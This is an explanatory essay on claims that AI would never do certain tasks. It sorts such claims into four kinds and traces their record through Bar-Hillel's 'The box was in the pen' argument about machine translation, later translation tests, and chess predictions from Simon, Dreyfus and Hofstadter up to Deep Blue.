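# Claims that AI will never do a task: the record from machine translation to Winograd schemas and mathematics

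## What it means to say that AI will never do a task

For as long as there have been computers, people have said that computers would never do certain tasks, such as playing good chess, composing music, driving a car or translating between languages. Computers now do all four, and there are many similar cases in the history of artificial intelligence (AI). The technology site Digital Trends (2018) called predicting what computers can't do "a fool's errand", because the sceptics had been proved wrong almost every time. It then listed six things that AI could not yet do, starting with writing funny jokes.

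That verdict is a journalist's impression, not a count. A failed prediction that AI will never do a task makes a better story than one that still holds, so the famous examples are not a fair sample. Optimists have been wrong too. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes a field that has swung since the 1950s between optimistic promises with heavy investment and disappointment with reduced funding. Self-driving cars and housekeeping robots turned out to be much harder to build than many people had expected. Still, enough predictions of "never" have failed to need explaining. The explanation varies from case to case, partly because people mean quite different things by "never".

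### Four kinds of claim

An impossibility claim is a statement that AI will never do a named task, or will not do it in the foreseeable future. Many are conditional impossibility claims, which are statements that AI will never do the task by a certain method or without a certain ability. Including predictions with a date makes four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
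| Never at all | No machine will ever match general human intelligence. | One machine that does, however it works |
| Never by a given method | No program built from hand-written rules will ever translate well. | A good translation program built from hand-written rules |
| Never without a given ability | No program will work out certain ambiguous pronouns without common sense. | A program that works them out and demonstrably lacks common sense |
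| Not for N years | No robot will help old people with several daily tasks before 2028. | Such a robot in 2027 |

People tend to drop a claim's conditions when they repeat it. A program that learns to translate from millions of examples doesn't refute the claim that computers can't translate using hand-written rules, but most people will remember that somebody said computers couldn't translate and that they now do.

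Claims that AI will never do a task without a given ability are the hardest to judge. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made one in 1960, when he argued that a computer could not translate "The box was in the pen" without knowing the usual sizes of boxes and pens. A similar expectation lay behind the Winograd schema challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. If a program passes, either it has the ability or the task never required it, and telling which requires a separate test for the ability. Treating the pass as proof of the ability makes the claim true by definition, so it no longer predicts anything.

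A claim with a date is the only one of the four that can be confirmed by waiting. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, sorts his forecasts under three labels: "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, and "not in my lifetime", which for him means not before 2050. In 2018 he predicted that before 2028 no robot would give old people physical help with a range of tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In the summer of 2026 he marked that forecast correct early because he knew of no solid demonstration of even one of those tasks.

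People can still disagree about whether a forecast with a date came true. When Brooks made his forecasts about flying cars, he meant a vehicle that drives on roads and also flies. Companies have since used the name for electric helicopters with several rotors and no wheels. Brooks does not think these count, and on the original meaning he is right, but he is also judging his own forecasts.

Some claims that set a date also give a probability, as in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine at least as good as people at nearly all mental work. If it arrived in 2040, that would not strictly contradict the title, but it would make the estimate look very bad.

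### One success against many failures

The claim that AI will never do a task covers every machine that anyone will ever build. One success therefore refutes it, but the failure of every machine so far doesn't prove it, because future machines remain untested. The physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) describes both patterns of reasoning in *Probability Theory*. Let A be "no machine will ever do this task" and B be "today's machines fail at it". If A is true, B must be true. So if B is false, we can deduce that A is false, but if B is true, A only becomes more plausible.

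How much more plausible? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Since A guarantees B,

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(B\mid \text{not }A)}.$$

Take someone who starts at 50% for "never", and who thinks that today's machines would very probably fail (95%) even if some later machine will succeed. Watching today's machines fail should move that person to about 51%. For the failures to count heavily, there must be some reason to think that a feasible task would have fallen by now. With 10% in place of 95%, the same failures push the figure to 91%. Sceptics rarely argue for this second number, and it does nearly all the work. (A hundred failures by a hundred similar machines don't help much, because they are close to being one failure observed a hundred times.)

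A mathematical proof is an exception because it can establish "never" without waiting for the future. Suppose a programmer had a checker that could take any program and always report correctly whether it would eventually stop or run for ever. The programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the checker reports that it will stop, and stops if the checker reports that it won't. Either report would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) uses a classical computing problem to show limits on AI that follow from logic alone, and calls the problem unsolvable "with or without" AI.

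Results like this are secure, but narrower than they sound. The proof rules out a single checker that is right about *every* program. A machine could still be right about a great many programs, and the proof gives no reason to think that people can do better. The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had proved a similar result himself, noted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that critics had stated, without proof, that the human intellect was free of such limits.

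Landgrebe and Smith (2026) seek similar certainty about intelligence as a whole, arguing in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They reason that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the living person in a natural and social environment, and mathematics can model such systems only in part. They conclude that no program will reproduce what these systems do.

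Landgrebe and Smith's central technical argument concerns a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, but the wealth of a single player who keeps playing shrinks by about 5% a round, because the typical factor is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. They argue that human behaviour is also non-ergodic, so a program that learns from past data is not guaranteed to cope with what comes next.

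Unlike most impossibility claims, this one has a real argument behind it, but the argument falls short of a proof. A machine with no guarantee of success might still succeed, just as people get by in a changing world on what they learned from the past. The argument also depends on the premise that a machine must reproduce the whole human system to do what that system does. Landgrebe and Smith support this premise by pointing out that even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs the brain. That is evidence that brains need their parts, but it doesn't settle the question at issue, which is whether a quite different mechanism could do the same tasks.

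### Turing's list of disabilities

Turing addressed the usual objections in 1950, under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". The people who raise them grant that machines can do everything shown so far, but add, "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

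Turing wrote that "no support is usually offered" for claims that a machine will never do some task. He thought the claims came from people's experience with machines. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines are *necessarily* like that. Turing called this scientific induction from too small a sample, and compared it to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

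Turing then answered several of the items. He thought the complaint that machines show little diversity of behaviour was really about their limited storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was very rare, but the Manchester computer he worked with held about 165,000 binary digits and so had some 2^165,000 possible states. The complaint that machines cannot make mistakes, he argued, confused two kinds of error. An idealised machine never malfunctions, by definition, but it can easily print a false sentence, for instance when it generalises from limited evidence, as people do. He dismissed the item about enjoying strawberries and cream, saying that a machine might be made to enjoy them but that the attempt would be idiotic.

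Turing also observed in this passage that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things makes little impression, because people find the method "rather base". The observation still holds. A critic who reacts this way is objecting that machines have no inner life, and showing that a machine can do the task does not answer that objection.

Turing's diagnosis explains why people believed in these limits, but it does not show that the limits are unreal, since a belief with a poor origin can still be true. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, but he made a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. It concerned his imitation game (now called the Turing test), in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the game so well that an average questioner would have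 no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes.

Jaynes heard John von Neumann, another founder of computing, speak at Princeton in 1948, when somebody in the audience insisted that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann replied that if the questioner would "tell me precisely what it is that a machine cannot do", he could always make a machine to do just that. But a precise description of a task doesn't necessarily show how to do it. "Beat the world chess champion" is precise and contains no method. Von Neumann's reply is more useful as a demand, because anyone who says "never" should be able to say what would count as doing the task.

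### Tests, common sense and language models

AI researchers now usually meet that demand with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers used to score and compare systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds in its glossary that benchmarks often aim to represent real-world use. SWE-bench, for example, consists of 2,294 problems from real software projects, and a system solves a problem if its fix passes the project's own tests.

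Researchers use those 2,294 repairs as a proxy for skill at software engineering, a broader ability that they can't easily measure directly. A proxy can overstate or understate the ability it stands for. Landgrebe and Smith recount how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped reporting results on a checked subset of SWE-bench in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct repairs, which makes systems look worse than they are. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which makes them look better. Landgrebe and Smith use the episode to argue against claims of machine intelligence, but the faulty tests are evidence in the other direction.

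Sceptics have most often named commonsense reasoning as the ability that AI lacks. It means drawing everyday conclusions about objects, people and events from knowledge that nearly everyone has. Jaynes gives the example of a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out through a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman decides at once that the man is dishonest. Logic doesn't compel this conclusion, since the man might own the shop and be on his way home from a masquerade, having forgotten his key. The policeman draws on a large store of past experience, quickly and without noticing. Jaynes remarks that calling this "common sense" hides how complicated it is. Such reasoning is also hard to program, because people can't write down rules that they don't know they are using.

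Many of the recent cases involve language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to words in context. After "she put the kettle on to make a pot of", a good model gives "tea" a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. Programmers don't write rules for this. They train the model by running it over a great deal of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to make the words that actually occur more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one particular task. It matters for conditional claims because a model trained on thousands of similar questions may have reached its score in a different way from a model that has never seen one.

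### What a fair verdict needs

To judge an old claim fairly, we need to know its exact words, its date, the argument given for it, what happened afterwards, and which part of it failed. The wording comes first, as the most famous of these claims shows.

Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remarks are in the notes to her English translation of Menabrea's French article, *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, which the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces. Turing dated the remarks to 1842, the year of the French article, but her translation appeared in 1843.

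Later writers turned Lovelace's sentence into a law that no computer can ever do anything really new. She was writing about one design, and she wanted to guard against exaggerated ideas of it. She also warned that people who have overrated a new thing tend to undervalue it afterwards. She thought that only building the engine and seeing its results could settle, to everyone's satisfaction, whether it could follow mathematical analysis to its full extent.

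Turing read Lovelace in much the same way. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to her gave no reason to credit the engine with originality, though this did not show that it had none. He also made an argument that he thought had probably not occurred to her or Babbage. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that it could imitate any digital computer if it had enough storage and speed and the right program. If any digital computer can originate something, then a big enough Analytical Engine could too.

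Turing first replied to the general version that machines surprised him all the time. That is a weak answer, as he half conceded, because a critic can attribute the surprise to the person who feels it. His better answer was that the teacher of a machine that learns will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. Language models fit that description closely. Their makers choose the training procedure and the text, but could not write out step-by-step instructions for most of what the finished program does. The general version therefore fails because it requires that we "know how to order" whatever a machine does, but Lovelace's own sentence still holds for the machine she was describing, which took its orders from punched cards.

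## Machine translation and the sentence "The box was in the pen"

By the end of the 1950s, machine translation was a well-funded field whose researchers often made promises about it. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, visited most of the American research groups in late 1958. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on the problem full time, at a cost of about three million dollars a year. In June 1952, he had probably been the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on it.

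Some machine translation researchers thought they were nearly finished. Erwin Reifler in Seattle believed it would "not be very long" before researchers solved the remaining linguistic problems for several important languages. A newspaper quoted Ariadne Lukjanow of Georgetown University calling machine translation "no longer a theory but an accomplished fact". Bar-Hillel disagreed with both and thought he could prove them wrong.

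Bar-Hillel was writing about "fully automatic high quality translation", by which he meant translation done without human help and as good as an average qualified translator's. He did not require perfection, which matters when judging his claim.

### The argument

Bar-Hillel's proof is in a short appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In its example, a child called Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen. John was very happy." The proof assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Most languages use different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose correctly, though any competent reader of English does it without thinking. He did not allow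 a rule written only for this sentence, because it would be useless on the next example.

His argument has four steps.

1. Readers choose the playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.
2. Neither the story nor any dictionary or grammar supplies those sizes. A machine would therefore need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
3. Nobody can supply one. The facts that people know are in a sense infinite, and people infer most of them instead of storing them.
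4. Sentences like this turn up at least sometimes, so a machine working alone cannot match a human translator.

The first step is hard to fault. Bar-Hillel even noted that the reader is only almost certain, since the story might be a fairy tale or a dream.

The third step is much weaker. Bar-Hillel called the encyclopedia "surely utterly chimerical" and thought it hardly deserved discussion, but he did give a reason, which was that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody stores all these facts, and a machine that could infer them wouldn't need to store them either, just as a pocket calculator doesn't need to store every sum. Bar-Hillel half conceded this. He allowed that one could envisage a machine making the same inferences, but objected that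 there was "so far no serious proposal" for one. That is a fair description of research in 1960, but it can't support a claim about every imaginable program.

The fourth step has a smaller problem. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He argued that an occasional one was enough to make a human editor necessary. But he also wrote that he was comparing averages, since human translators make mistakes too. By that standard, a machine could mistranslate an occasional sentence of this kind and still match human translators.

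### Weaver's context and the last 20 per cent

Bar-Hillel was also attacking Warren Weaver's proposal for determining the meaning of an ambiguous word from the words around it. Weaver, of the Rockefeller Foundation, had made the proposal in a memorandum that he sent to some two hundred acquaintances in July 1949 and that did much to start the field. He argued that the N words on either side of an ambiguous word would make its meaning clear if N were large enough. The practical question was how small N could be and still give the right meaning in a tolerable share of cases.

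Bar-Hillel called it a fallacy to think that a computer could settle a word's meaning if it had enough context. Context is enough for an intelligent reader, who combines the surrounding words with what he already knows, but a computer in 1960 had only the surrounding words. His best illustration is a pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". Both contain the same words, so a program that chooses the French *plume* (a writing pen) whenever "inkstand" is nearby will be right about the first and wrong about the second, where "pen" means an enclosure.

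Bar-Hillel also criticized how researchers measured progress. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings because so many words are ambiguous. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, which reduces the total to 3⁴ = 81 renderings. Bar-Hillel borrowed the phrase "80% fallacy" from earlier researchers to describe the belief that such a program has almost finished the job. He argued that the remaining 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

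Bar-Hillel's warning about effort was sound, and anyone planning a research budget in 1960 should have listened to it. His claim about "every conceivable effort" was a different one, and he offered no separate argument for it.

### "Foreseeable future" or "altogether"

Bar-Hillel made two different claims about how long fully automatic high-quality translation would remain impossible. He opens the appendix by calling it a dream that will not come true "in the foreseeable future", and he repeats the phrase after presenting the argument. In the main survey, though, he described the appendix as an almost complete demonstration that the goal was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". In an earlier article for *American Scientist*, according to Time magazine, he gave up all hope that any machine would acceptably translate a real literary work.

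Nothing built in the next thirty years came close to refuting the hedged version of the claim, but the unhedged version failed.

The survey also contains a conditional claim of impossibility that has held up better than either. Discussing the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Bar-Hillel wrote that he did not believe a machine would ever consistently translate well if it could not learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". The systems that eventually translated well all learn. He ended the survey by saying he had left aside speculation about learning machines. His demonstration therefore concerned hand-written programs, and "imaginable" was too broad a word for them.

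He advised pairing the machine with a human post-editor, who would correct its output, instead of waiting for full automation. Where the program could not settle on one rendering, it should print several for the editor to choose from, and never select one merely because it was more frequent. He particularly disliked the fashionable compromise of a smooth translation that was right about 95% of the time, because readers would have no warning of the other 5%. He called the result low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". He thought that, with a concentrated effort, translation centres using such partnerships could be running within three to five years.

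### Masterman's reply

The quickest detailed reply came from Margaret Masterman, director of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, who had seen the argument in a report of February 1959. In *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, Masterman (1959) first objected to the example. She reported that English speakers did not understand the sentence when they heard it, and argued that it was a trick, made by swapping the nouns in the ordinary sentence "The pen is in the box". She thought a fair counter-example should come from a real text, with at least a page of its context, and that ordinary people should be able to understand it.

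Masterman then wrote a page of context for the sentence, in the voice of a pompous child psychiatrist. A small boy keeps putting his favourite box at his mother's feet, so she moves it to his play-pen. The boy decides that things go in the pen and adds an inkstand, some cushions and his mother's apron. Masterman wrote that the trick was to turn the machine "not into a mathematician, but into a sociologist". Her program would first list the most frequent words and phrases in the passage, including "in the pen". It would then translate that phrase the same way throughout, using the sense it had correctly found at the first occurrence.

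This doesn't answer Bar-Hillel, because her passage mentions a play-pen before the difficult sentence and his did not. Her program also has to get the first "in the pen" right by some other means, which was the problem he had posed. She was also defending an easier goal, translation that was "reasonably idiomatic". Her general view has held up better than her procedure. She took from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy the idea that the basic unit of language is a word in a context of use, and concluded that a machine should look for patterns in what people write. Bar-Hillel found her group "highly speculative" and saw no evidence that its ideas would ever yield effective methods.

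### What happened to the sentence

Researchers tried to build the encyclopedia by hand. In the 1980s some translation projects used large structured collections of facts about the world, and Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project (from "encyclopedia") to write down common sense in general. Neither approach produced a good general translator.

Around 1990, researchers at IBM developed statistical translation, which used large collections of texts that people had already translated instead of an encyclopedia and a hand-written grammar. A program counted which phrases in one language usually matched which phrases in the other, then picked the combination that scored best. This was close to the frequency-based guessing that Bar-Hillel had warned against. Google adopted statistical translation for its translation service in 2006. In late 2016 it began switching to neural translation, in which a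 network trained on pairs of translated sentences processes a whole sentence and produces its translation word by word.

Published tests of the pen sentence itself are rare, but there are good tests of sentences that work the same way. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, used sentences containing pronouns. French has a masculine and a feminine "they", so if Fred and George knock at Jane and Susan's door "but they did not answer", a translator has to work out who failed to answer, as in a Winograd schema. In *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, Davis (2016) reported that, unsurprisingly, no program could do this. In July 2016 the translation services of Google, Bing and Yandex even used the masculine form for "The girls sang a song and they danced", where "they" can only mean the girls. Davis thought it possible that French and its relatives would lose grammatical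 gender before AI could solve such problems.

The most thorough test, *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020), took its title from Bar-Hillel and used 600 pairs of Chinese sentences written for the purpose. The two sentences in a pair share an ambiguous word or structure, but common sense requires a different reading in each. For example, one Chinese word means "assault" when an army does it to a building and "research" when engineers do it to a technical problem. For every sentence, the system had to score a correct English translation higher than an incorrect one.

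The better of their two neural systems chose correctly 60.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and even that overstates how well it resolved the ambiguity. In 69% of the pairs it got exactly one sentence right, which means that it read the ambiguous part the same way both times. These figures imply that it got both right in only about 26% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. This is the same mistake as the inkstand one, sixty years later. Two years before, researchers at Microsoft had announced human parity in translating news from Chinese to English, so a system's average quality was evidently a poor guide to this particular weakness.

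Two other results in the same study suggested how to fix it. Accuracy kept rising as He and colleagues increased the training data from one million sentence pairs to nine million, with no sign of levelling off. And BERT, a language model trained on ordinary English text rather than translations, picked the sensible English version 71.2% of the time without seeing the Chinese. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the scoring methods differed. Still, general text seemed to contain some of the missing knowledge. Liu, Wang and colleagues confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* (2023) that building such pretrained knowledge into translation systems helps.

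Commercial systems meanwhile improved unevenly. *Google Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2022) is a running list of easy sentences that they mistranslated. Davis warned that the list was not a benchmark, because he chose sentences that caused trouble. But comparing it with his July 2021 version shows how four services' translations of the same sentences changed (Google, Bing, Systran and DeepL).

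| Sentence | What the system must work out | Correct in July 2021 | Correct in April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pierre called to Julia and her sister but they didn't hear him" (into French) | "They" are women | DeepL | DeepL, Google |
| "The mechanic who we called to fix the clock doesn't work any longer" (into French) | Mechanics have jobs, clocks function | DeepL | DeepL, Google |
| A French sentence about choosing an *avocat* at the grocery store (into English) | Grocers sell avocados, not lawyers | DeepL | DeepL |
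| "The dog that I gave to my sister is pregnant" (into French) | The dog is female | Google, Bing | None |

Also in 2022, *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* gave a similar example from Czech, in which a neural system handled the names, punctuation and grammar of a Winograd-type sentence almost perfectly and missed only the choice that needed common sense. In May 2023, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* still used the Chinese sentences as a hard test for large language models.

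In February 2026, the blog The Universe of Discourse (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude what "pen" means in "the box was in the pen", without giving it the story about Little John. Claude answered that the word most likely meant a playpen or an animal pen, since a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. That is the right answer, and Bar-Hillel gave the same reason for it. Taken alone, it is weak evidence, because linguists have discussed this sentence for over sixty years and Claude's training data surely includes some of that discussion. A new sentence would be a better test. Still, Claude picked the right meaning, which Bar-Hillel had claimed no imaginable program would do.

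### Where the argument broke

Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the correct sense of "pen" requires knowledge from outside the text, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write that knowledge down explicitly. People hardly ever write that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen, but they constantly write about putting toys in boxes, children in playpens and pens in pockets. A language model trained on enough such sentences learns to use the relative sizes they imply. The Universe of Discourse says that the universal encyclopedia now exists and that Claude has ingested it.

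Not everyone accepts that this counts. In Asia Times in 2020, the mathematician Jonathan Tennenbaum used the pen sentence to argue that machine translation was only "a useful form of cheating", since it did not reproduce what happens in a human mind. It may not, but Bar-Hillel's claim was about whether a computer could determine the meaning of a word, so a program that does this by unfamiliar means still counts.

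Bar-Hillel was correct that a machine that knows nothing else cannot work out what "pen" means in this sentence from the words around it. But much of the knowledge it lacked turned out to be available from the words around "pen" and "box" in millions of other sentences. Weaver had the right raw material but no way to use it on that scale. In 1959 a program at Harvard could translate Russian word by word at about 25 words a minute on a UNIVAC II, a computer whose time cost a hundred times as much as a human translator's. Bar-Hillel's distrust of statistics was reasonable advice for such machines, but it was his worst misjudgement as a view of what statistics could ever do for translation.

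### Machine translation in 2026

The leading language models of 2026 probably translate ordinary prose between widely used languages as well as the average qualified translator, which was Bar-Hillel's standard. No single score can show whether they meet it, because the answer depends on the languages, the kind of text and how serious a mistake would be. In much of the translation trade, a machine now writes the draft and a professional corrects it, the role Bar-Hillel gave to a post-editor. The danger he saw in smooth output remains, because a fluent error is easy to miss.

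The gap is wider for languages with little written material. Language models can translate passably into Kalamang, a small language of Indonesia, when given a grammar book and a dictionary. But they seem to rely mainly on the example sentences and get little from the explanations of grammar.

Professionals still find plenty to object to in machine translations of writing that depends on culture or style. Languagehat's *More on AI Translation* quotes a translator who worked on a Spanish version of an American notice that compared water pollution to rubber duckies. Her colleague from Mexico City found the literal phrase bizarre because the toy has no special place in Mexican culture, and as she remembers it, they just wrote "toys". ChatGPT translated the same line literally. She judged its Spanish grammatically correct but uninspired, which an editor might also say of a human translator's work.

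## Chess and Go

Chess requires none of the everyday knowledge that early translation programs lacked. Its rules are short and the winner is clear, so a forecast about chess is easy to check. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also predicted that within those ten years a computer would discover an important new theorem and write music that critics would respect. A Russian researcher thought the chess estimate was conservative.

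IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Simon had predicted nearly forty years earlier that a computer would beat the champion, but it happened three decades later than he expected. His critics misjudged what playing chess well requires.

### What Dreyfus wrote

The most famous critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. His report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), compared Simon's forecast with the results so far, which were poor. A program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player, but on a six-by-six board. Simon's own program, written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, two years before Simon's deadline.

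Simon's group recorded a chess player thinking aloud. The player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and then started working through possible moves and replies. Dreyfus called noticing the piece "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out", and argued that programs could only count out. Simon believed that the player had also been searching when he noticed the undefended piece, but unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, anyone with such a fast and accurate unconscious search would switch to a slow conscious one halfway through.

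He also argued that a program couldn't score positions well. A program that can't search to the end of the game has to judge the positions where it stops, which requires knowing, among other things, which pieces are in danger. But danger depends on what defends the piece, who is ahead, whether a forced checkmate is coming and much else, and some of these things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He concluded that a shortened definition of danger would make the machine play crudely, while an attempt to include everything would send the program round in a circle, so that it never moved.

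Dreyfus drew a strong conclusion about digital computers, though not quite "never". In this report's terms, it was a conditional impossibility claim. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess and Go in one that was "amenable to only a small extent" to digital computers. He wrote that significant progress there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. He also conceded that chess was in principle the same kind of problem as simpler games, and that it was unclear how refined a program's definitions would have to be for good play.

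### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a chess program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and lost in 37 moves. According to the game archive *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, Mac Hack was the first program to play in a human tournament and gain an official rating.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had arranged the game and enjoyed it enormously. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he reported that Dreyfus was "very roundly trounced". A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves, and its only comment was Dreyfus's own statement that programs could not play even amateur chess. By Papert's account, Dreyfus replied indignantly that this misquoted him, because he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

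Later retellings have been less accurate than the newsletter. The chess history *MacHack Attack* attributes to Dreyfus the claim that no computer program could defeat even a ten-year-old child, but he had reported only that one child beat one program. In other versions, he said that computers would never play a good game of chess.

Dreyfus's defence is right about the sentence, which is in the present tense and was roughly true when he wrote it. It doesn't cover the rest of the report, which used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that "the boundary is near". Papert pressed him on this point. If Dreyfus dismissed Mac Hack because it was a good tournament player but not a champion, Papert argued, then the boundary lay above the level of most human players, and hoping for machines with ordinary human competence was no delusion. But if Mac Hack did count as significant progress, Dreyfus's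 way of locating the boundary had failed. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus and subtitled his memo "A Budget of Fallacies", but Dreyfus had no easy answer to this argument.

The game proved little about Mac Hack's strength. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, rates him lower, as a beginner.

Dreyfus revised his view over decades, and his book preserves the stages because each edition kept the older text. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) reprints his verdict from the first edition of 1972 that Mac Hack had "reached a point of saturation", which he thought was just what one would expect given the limits of digital computers. By the 1979 edition he had to deal with CHESS 4.5, a Northwestern University program that had won the Minnesota Open against experts two years earlier.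 He now granted that a world champion program was "in principle possible", because the rules of chess fix in advance what is relevant. But he still predicted that some human experts would go on beating the best programs wherever expertise came from experience, which turned out to be false for chess.

### Hofstadter's conjecture

The same year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder claim in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He predicted that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat anyone in the world at it. A program that could beat anyone, he wrote, would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. Asked to play, it might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and see it whole, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess. He offered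 this as a speculation and warned that he might change his mind.

A program that beat everyone at chess but plainly lacked general intelligence would refute him. For a long time it was unclear whether such a program would ever exist. David Levy, an International Master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 conference where a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Five years later the programs Hitech and Deep Thought beat two respected grandmasters, and IBM began the project that became Deep Blue.

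### How Deep Blue searched

Deep Blue did what Dreyfus had called "counting out", on an enormous scale. It generated the legal moves from the current position, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, and so on. Where it stopped, it scored the position with a formula. A typical formula gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, then adjusts for factors such as where the pieces stand and how safe the king is. The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would always choose its best move, until it had a value for every move available in the current position.

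A chess player has about 35 legal moves in an average position. Looking 14 single moves ahead, seven for each side, means 35^14 lines of play, or about 4 × 10^21. Programs avoid most of this work by pruning. If one reply by the opponent makes a move worse than an alternative, the program can skip the other replies to that move. With ideal pruning, the number of lines falls to roughly its square root, 35^7, or about 64 billion. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed about five minutes.

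Deep Blue's speed explains most of its success. CHESS 4.5 looked at around three million positions per move. At three minutes a move, a normal tournament pace, Deep Blue could look at 36 billion, or 12,000 times as many. Even with good pruning, each further move of look-ahead multiplies the work by about six, so the extra computing added only about five moves. Dreyfus had been right in 1979 that deeper search would take exponentially more computing. He had also identified the right question, which was how far brute force could make up for strategy and judgement, and the five extra moves turned out to make up for a great deal.

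Deeper search also undid Dreyfus's argument about danger. A formula that only counts pieces can't detect a threat to a rook. But a program that plays out the next few moves reaches positions where the rook has been captured, and the count is lower there. Deep Blue could therefore play superbly with definitions that Dreyfus would have called crude. Papert came close to making this point in 1968, when he complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do.

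### Champion without general intelligence

Deep Blue did not resemble the bored poetry lover that Hofstadter had imagined. Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it contained astonishingly little knowledge even of chess. It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move, and could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or determine whether a bishop now on a black square could ever reach a white one.

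Davis declared the conjecture disproved slightly too soon, after the first match, in 1996, which Kasparov won. He thought that match supported Hofstadter's deeper idea, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Kasparov still had this ability in the 1997 match, but he lost. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't, a claim that may well be true but is no longer about chess.

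Hofstadter mistakenly treated the way people play chess as the only way to play it. His observation about people was reasonable, because everyone who played extremely well in 1979 was also generally intelligent and could talk about poetry. He accepted his mistake in 1996, when he said he had come to realise that chess did not require thought.

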